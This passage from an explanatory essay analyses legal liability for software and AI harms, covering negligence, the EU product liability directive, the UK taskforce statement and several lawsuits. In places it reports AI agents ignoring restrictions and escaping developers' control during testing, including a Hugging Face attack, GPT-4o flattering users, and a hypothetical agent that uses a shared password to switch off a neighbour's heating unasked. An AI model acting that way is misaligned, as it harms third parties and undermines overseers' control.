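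The argument for copying confidential reporting is that the people who know most about a failure usually have the most to lose by describing it. Confidential reports would also capture small failures that fall below the legal thresholds. Allspaw wanted to know what had convinced Knight's technician that all eight servers were ready. The technician would speak more freely to an investigator who could not punish anyone. The same presumably applies to the OpenAI staff who saw an alert in June 2026 and let the test continue.

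Knight's case also suggests an objection to no-blame investigations. The fullest account of the accident comes from a regulator that was building a case, and there is no reason to think Knight would have published as much voluntarily. But aviation investigators, who work without assigning blame, can demand records and testimony, and they take control of the wreckage. A no-blame system for AI would need similar powers, which the outside researchers at OpenAI did not have. METR has proposed independent investigations with much of the same access, but it cannot compel companies to grant it.

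The comparison with aviation is also weaker because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a finding about one crash can protect thousands of later flights. Developers may replace an AI model within months, perhaps before an investigation has finished. Findings about permissions, alerts and shutdown would still apply to the next model, but investigators would have to repeat their experiments on it to learn whether their explanation of why the earlier model ignored a restriction also applies.

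## Who is liable when software or AI causes harm

After losing money in the market from its accident, Knight Capital paid a $12 million SEC penalty for inadequate controls, equal to about 2.6% of the loss. The bug did not by itself break the market access rule, and the SEC would have had grounds for a case even if the router had never malfunctioned.

The Knight Capital case leaves most questions about liability open, because Knight suffered most of the harm from software it had written itself and so had no supplier to sue. The SEC did not decide whether Knight owed anything to the other investors who had traded at distorted prices. In an AI accident, the developer and the injured party are usually different, and the injured party may never have dealt with the model's developer, the product's seller or its user.

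### Why software makers have often escaped liability

Software suppliers usually limit their liability by contract, for example to the fees the customer has paid. Companies that offer AI agents can do the same. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. Such a term does not normally bind someone outside the contract whom the agent harms, but that person usually cannot enforce the contract's promises either.

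Strangers can sue in negligence, but not easily if their loss is purely financial, meaning that it does not result from injury or property damage. For such losses, English courts generally require a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant, as HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains. One reason for this limit is that a single mistake can cost a vast number of people money. Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, and without the limit anyone who had bought or sold those stocks at a bad price could have sued.

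Under product liability law, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. But the law developed around mass-produced goods, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) reviews the same disagreement about AI. Kostina Prifti classes AI systems as services because they rely on skill and their results vary. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn thinks product liability is poorly suited to "thinking algorithms" that select their own information or decide in real time.

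Australian law has defined software as goods since 2010, and Nguyen argues that AI is a kind of software. A developer who persuaded an Australian judge of the slogan "AI is not software" might therefore escape the law on defective goods.

### Negligence, defects and foreseeability

To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and thereby caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. American lawyers often explain the standard of care with the Learned Hand test, named after a judge, which Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, applies to AI. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

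cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that a second technician could have checked Knight's servers for $500, and that the $460 million loss had fallen on other people:

500 ÷ 460,000,000 ≈ 1 in 920,000

Knight would have been careless to skip the check if the check reduced the chance of the accident by more than one in 920,000. An unchecked installation was very likely riskier than that.

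The test is much harder to apply to a trained model. Nobody can say how far another month of training would have reduced the chance of a destructive command, and the claimant also has to show that the extra care would have prevented this particular harm. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called loss of chance:

damages = total harm × probability that the carelessness caused it

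If there is a 40% probability that careless training caused a $100,000 loss, the claimant receives $40,000. Someone still has to estimate the 40%.

American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, such as one car with a missing bolt, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. A design defect is present in every copy. The claimant usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, so much of the dispute is again about whether the maker was careless. By analogy, Knight's eighth server had a manufacturing defect, because it did not match the other seven, while the broken counter was a design defect in the old program. Herbosch expects courts to treat most harmful AI outputs as design defects, because they come from training.

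Foreseeability causes the most argument about liability for AI, and *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) illustrates the difficulty. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that severely burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords found the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

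In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of extremely hot liquid at a factory. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because it could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. In both cases a known source of heat burned someone in an unexpected way. The results differ because the judges described the foreseeable danger narrowly in *Doughty* and broadly in the other case. Judges will have the same choice when an AI agent causes harm in a way nobody imagined.

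### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 made the start date one day earlier, because the original wording would have left products launched on 9 December under neither set of rules. Each member state has to pass its own law to give the directive effect, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

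Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, which ends the argument over whether it is one. DataGuidance's *EU* points out that the preamble also counts a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person could claim against both the company that sells an agent and the developer of the model inside it. A company that substantially modifies a product and then markets it also counts as its manufacturer, and some retraining of a model would presumably count as substantial modification.

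A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product is affected by any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

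Article 10 makes it easier to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. A court will presume a defect in any of these circumstances:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. This easier standard could greatly help people harmed by trained models, since even OpenAI could not say with confidence which change had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

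Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer could try to use this defence for behaviour that emerged from training. But the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that continues to update a model cannot rely only on what experts knew when the model was launched. Member states may keep existing laws that rule out the defence, or rule it out for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

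The directive's biggest limit is the range of harm it covers. It applies only to harm suffered by natural persons, and only to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. Knight could not have claimed under it, and neither could PocketOS for its customers' booking records. The directive also does not cover an experimental model that its developer has neither marketed nor put into service in the EU. This matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never released. Where the directive does apply, it offers strong protection, because no contract can exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

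### The English statement

English law also has strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, thinks the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Act would probably cover a defective model in a car but not the same model on a website. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this.

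The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that contract and negligence law can deal with most cases. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable, and nobody can be liable for it in the way an employer is liable for an employee. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability if the harm comes from an unforeseeable or badly tested use.

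The taskforce is tougher on developers when AI acts autonomously. It considers developers, and companies that deploy AI, highly likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes by itself "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). The words "of the kind" suggest the broad approach taken in the Edinburgh manhole case. In its draft statement, the taskforce also considered whether a developer could escape liability because its model had learned new behaviour, as sometimes happens when the cause is an unforeseeable natural disaster. It thought courts would be slow to accept this, partly because they prefer to find somebody liable.

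Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compared deliberate misuse of AI by another person to a stabbing, for which the knife manufacturer is not normally liable. An English developer could therefore be more exposed to liability if its agent breaks into a company by itself than if a criminal tells the agent to do so.

Some organisations owe duties that they cannot pass on to others. In an example from A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a hospital trust uses an outside developer's AI diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

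### Three North American cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. A passenger had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family, and the chatbot wrongly told the passenger that they could apply for the reduction after travelling. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

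The loss was purely financial, but the tribunal readily found a duty of care because the passenger was the airline's customer. It did not need to know why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, and a typing error in an ordinary web page would have led to the same result. English law is less settled, since the taskforce found no English authority for treating a chatbot's statement as the company's own. It thinks a court is more likely to do so if the company presents the chatbot as its authorised representative.

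*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long use of a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the app was defective and its maker negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge, assuming the allegations were true as judges do at that stage, allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its output. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

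The judge's distinction between design and ideas works well for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a model's tendency to say harmful things, because developers produce that tendency through training, which is part of the design, but users encounter it only in the output.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed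 only 27 such incidents. The case is at its earliest stage, and these claims remain allegations.

The state is not claiming damages for negligence. It relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains. It also requests penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation:

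80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI. But the state also alleges that the company misled its users, and the total would be far larger if a court counted each misled user as a violation. A June 2026 Florida lawsuit over ChatGPT may do more to clarify ordinary liability law, because it includes claims of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

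OpenAI's spokesman replied that California was singling the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but in a negligence case the statement would help the claimant, because a company can hardly call a danger unforeseeable if all its competitors have identified it.

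### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch and the taskforce both think existing law can handle AI without a wholly new system. Courts have adapted the law of negligence to new machines for generations, and they do not require a victim to show that anyone predicted exactly how the harm would happen. A developer that releases an agent able to find weaknesses in computer systems can foresee break-ins, even if it cannot tell which weakness the agent will use.

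This argument is convincing on foreseeability, but a claimant has to prove more than that. A developer might foresee that its agent could break into someone's system, take every reasonable precaution and still fail to prevent it. English negligence law is clear that the victim then gets nothing, even if they did nothing wrong. The taskforce, which was asked to explain English law and not to propose reforms, accepts this. It concluded that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", apart from the narrow exceptions.

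Supporters of strict liability argue that victims can seldom prove an AI company was careless, because the company holds the logs, the training data and most of the expertise. They also compare advanced AI to blasting with explosives, which remains dangerous however carefully people do it, and for which American courts already impose strict liability. Nguyen adds that developers are usually best placed to reduce the danger and can spread the cost of the remaining accidents across all their customers through prices.

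Strict liability can also affect whether a company does something at all, not only how carefully it does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to gain $5 million from an experiment that will cause other people an average of $8 million in harm, even with reasonable care. Under negligence law, a careful company pays for none of that harm, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the harm, so it expects to lose $3 million and cancels the experiment.

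Herbosch is closer to these supporters than the article's title suggests. The article proposes treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. Herbosch also accepts that victims will often need help, such as a presumption in their favour, to prove negligence or causation.

The European Commission proposed such a presumption in 2022 in a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger and called for a law that would also cover development and testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) likewise reports that recent incidents have increased concern about harm before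 release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mainly covers what companies must do before an accident, rather than how victims are compensated afterwards.

### Innovation, insurance and blame for users

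The strongest objection to strict liability concerns innovation. Developers cannot charge for all the good their work does, for example when better self-driving cars prevent accidents years later. If the imaginary experiment also brought the public $10 million in benefits that the company could not charge for, cancelling it would be a mistake:

5 + 10 − 8 = $7 million net benefit

Herbosch thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk. This is a good argument for subsidising valuable research, but a weaker one for leaving strangers harmed by an experiment to bear the loss.

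Insurance could protect small developers from ruin, but AI failures are hard to insure because many customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, so that claims average $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in well under 1% of years. If one flaw affects every customer at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Few insurers could cover that without a cap. The EU's directive permits national compensation schemes for victims when a liable company is insolvent, and requires the Commission to report on the availability of insurance by December 2030.

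Users may also deserve some of the blame. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis. Making only the developer pay would give the doctor little reason to take care, and might discourage the developer from releasing a tool that is useful despite its errors. Herbosch would hold users responsible to the extent that they can understand the risk. A doctor who has a tool's published error rates can understand it much better than a passenger in a self-driving car can.

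English courts can reduce a claimant's damages for contributory negligence. In the taskforce's example, a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is hazardous would probably receive less. The EU's directive permits a similar reduction when the injured person is at fault. Neither rule reduces what a developer owes a bystander who did nothing wrong.

### A missed server update

Suppose a company sells home heating systems and controls the boilers from eight servers. A technician updates only seven of the servers. The old program on the eighth does not respond to the signal that the water is hot enough, and a tenant suffers burns.

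The tenant has an easy case in negligence. The company owes its users a duty to avoid injuring them, and comparing the eight servers would have taken almost no effort. An engineer can run the old program to show that it caused the overheating. Burns are a foreseeable result of a faulty boiler control, so it doesn't matter that nobody foresaw which server the technician would miss.

The tenant would also succeed under the EU's directive. The boiler obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, and the company controlled the missing update. The development-risk defence would fail because anyone who compared the servers could have discovered the defect. Strict liability under the English Act of 1987 is less certain, because the faulty program was on a server and not inside the boiler.

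The two kinds of liability lead to different results if the company was careful. Suppose a second technician had checked the installation with a good comparison tool, but the tool failed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected. The negligence claim might then fail, while the claim under the directive would still succeed.

The type of harm can matter even more. If the same bug in the old program had only raised the heating bills of some small businesses, those businesses would not have been covered by the directive and would have had to rely mainly on their contracts.

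### An agent that turns off a neighbour's heating

In a second imaginary case, a block of flats divides one heating bill among its residents. One resident asks an AI agent to reduce the bill. The agent finds that the installer used the same password in every flat. Although nobody told it to touch another flat, it logs in to the heating system of a neighbour who is away and switches it off. The pipes freeze and burst, ruining the neighbour's furniture.

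The neighbour sues the company that sold the agent. If the judge describes the danger narrowly, as a burst pipe caused by an installer's shared password, the company could not have foreseen it. If the judge describes it as unauthorised access that damages someone's property, the company will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable after the publicity about Hugging Face. The company would have had a better argument if it had sold the agent in 2023, when far fewer cases were known.

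The neighbour's lawyer also has to show how the company was careless. Arguing that it trained the model badly would require evidence about how different training would have changed the model's behaviour. The lawyer could far more easily argue that the company should have restricted the agent to its customer's own heating system, because engineers know how to do that and it would certainly have prevented the damage. A claimant therefore has good reason to argue that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures, even if the agent's behaviour had no ordinary explanation.

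Under the EU's directive, the company might deny an obvious malfunction, because the agent did reduce the bill. But a product can work as its user wished and still be unsafe for other people. If the model was too complex for the neighbour to prove a defect, showing that a defect was likely could be enough. The installer's careless password would not reduce what the company owed the neighbour. The model's developer might avoid liability by proving that the defect came from how the company designed the finished product, for example from the access it gave the agent.

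A broader rule of strict liability for advanced AI would make most of this unnecessary. The neighbour would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage. The company could then try to recover some of the money from the installer.

### When "bug" and "emergent" change the result

In most of these disputes, whether the failure is called an AI failure or a conventional software failure matters less than the kind of harm, the relationship between the parties and the precautions that were available. The label does affect a few legal questions.

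| Legal question | If the failure is a bug | If the behaviour emerged from training |
|---|---|---|
| Was the company careless? | Not necessarily, since careful programmers also make mistakes | Possibly, if harm of that kind was foreseeable and a reasonable precaution was missing |
| Is there a manufacturing defect in American law? | Yes, if one copy departs from the design; usually not if every copy has the bug | Usually not, so the claimant must show a design defect |
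| Is the product defective under the EU's directive? | Yes, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect | The same |
| Can the company use the development-risk defence? | Seldom, because a test or inspection could usually have found the bug | Perhaps, if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Can a business recover purely financial loss under the directive? | No | No |

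The development-risk defence could also change how companies describe their failures. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI had a commercial reason to blame a few lines of old instructions instead of the model. A company facing a claim under the directive might prefer to blame the model, because it would be hard to persuade a judge that nobody could have discovered a mistake in three sentences of English instructions.
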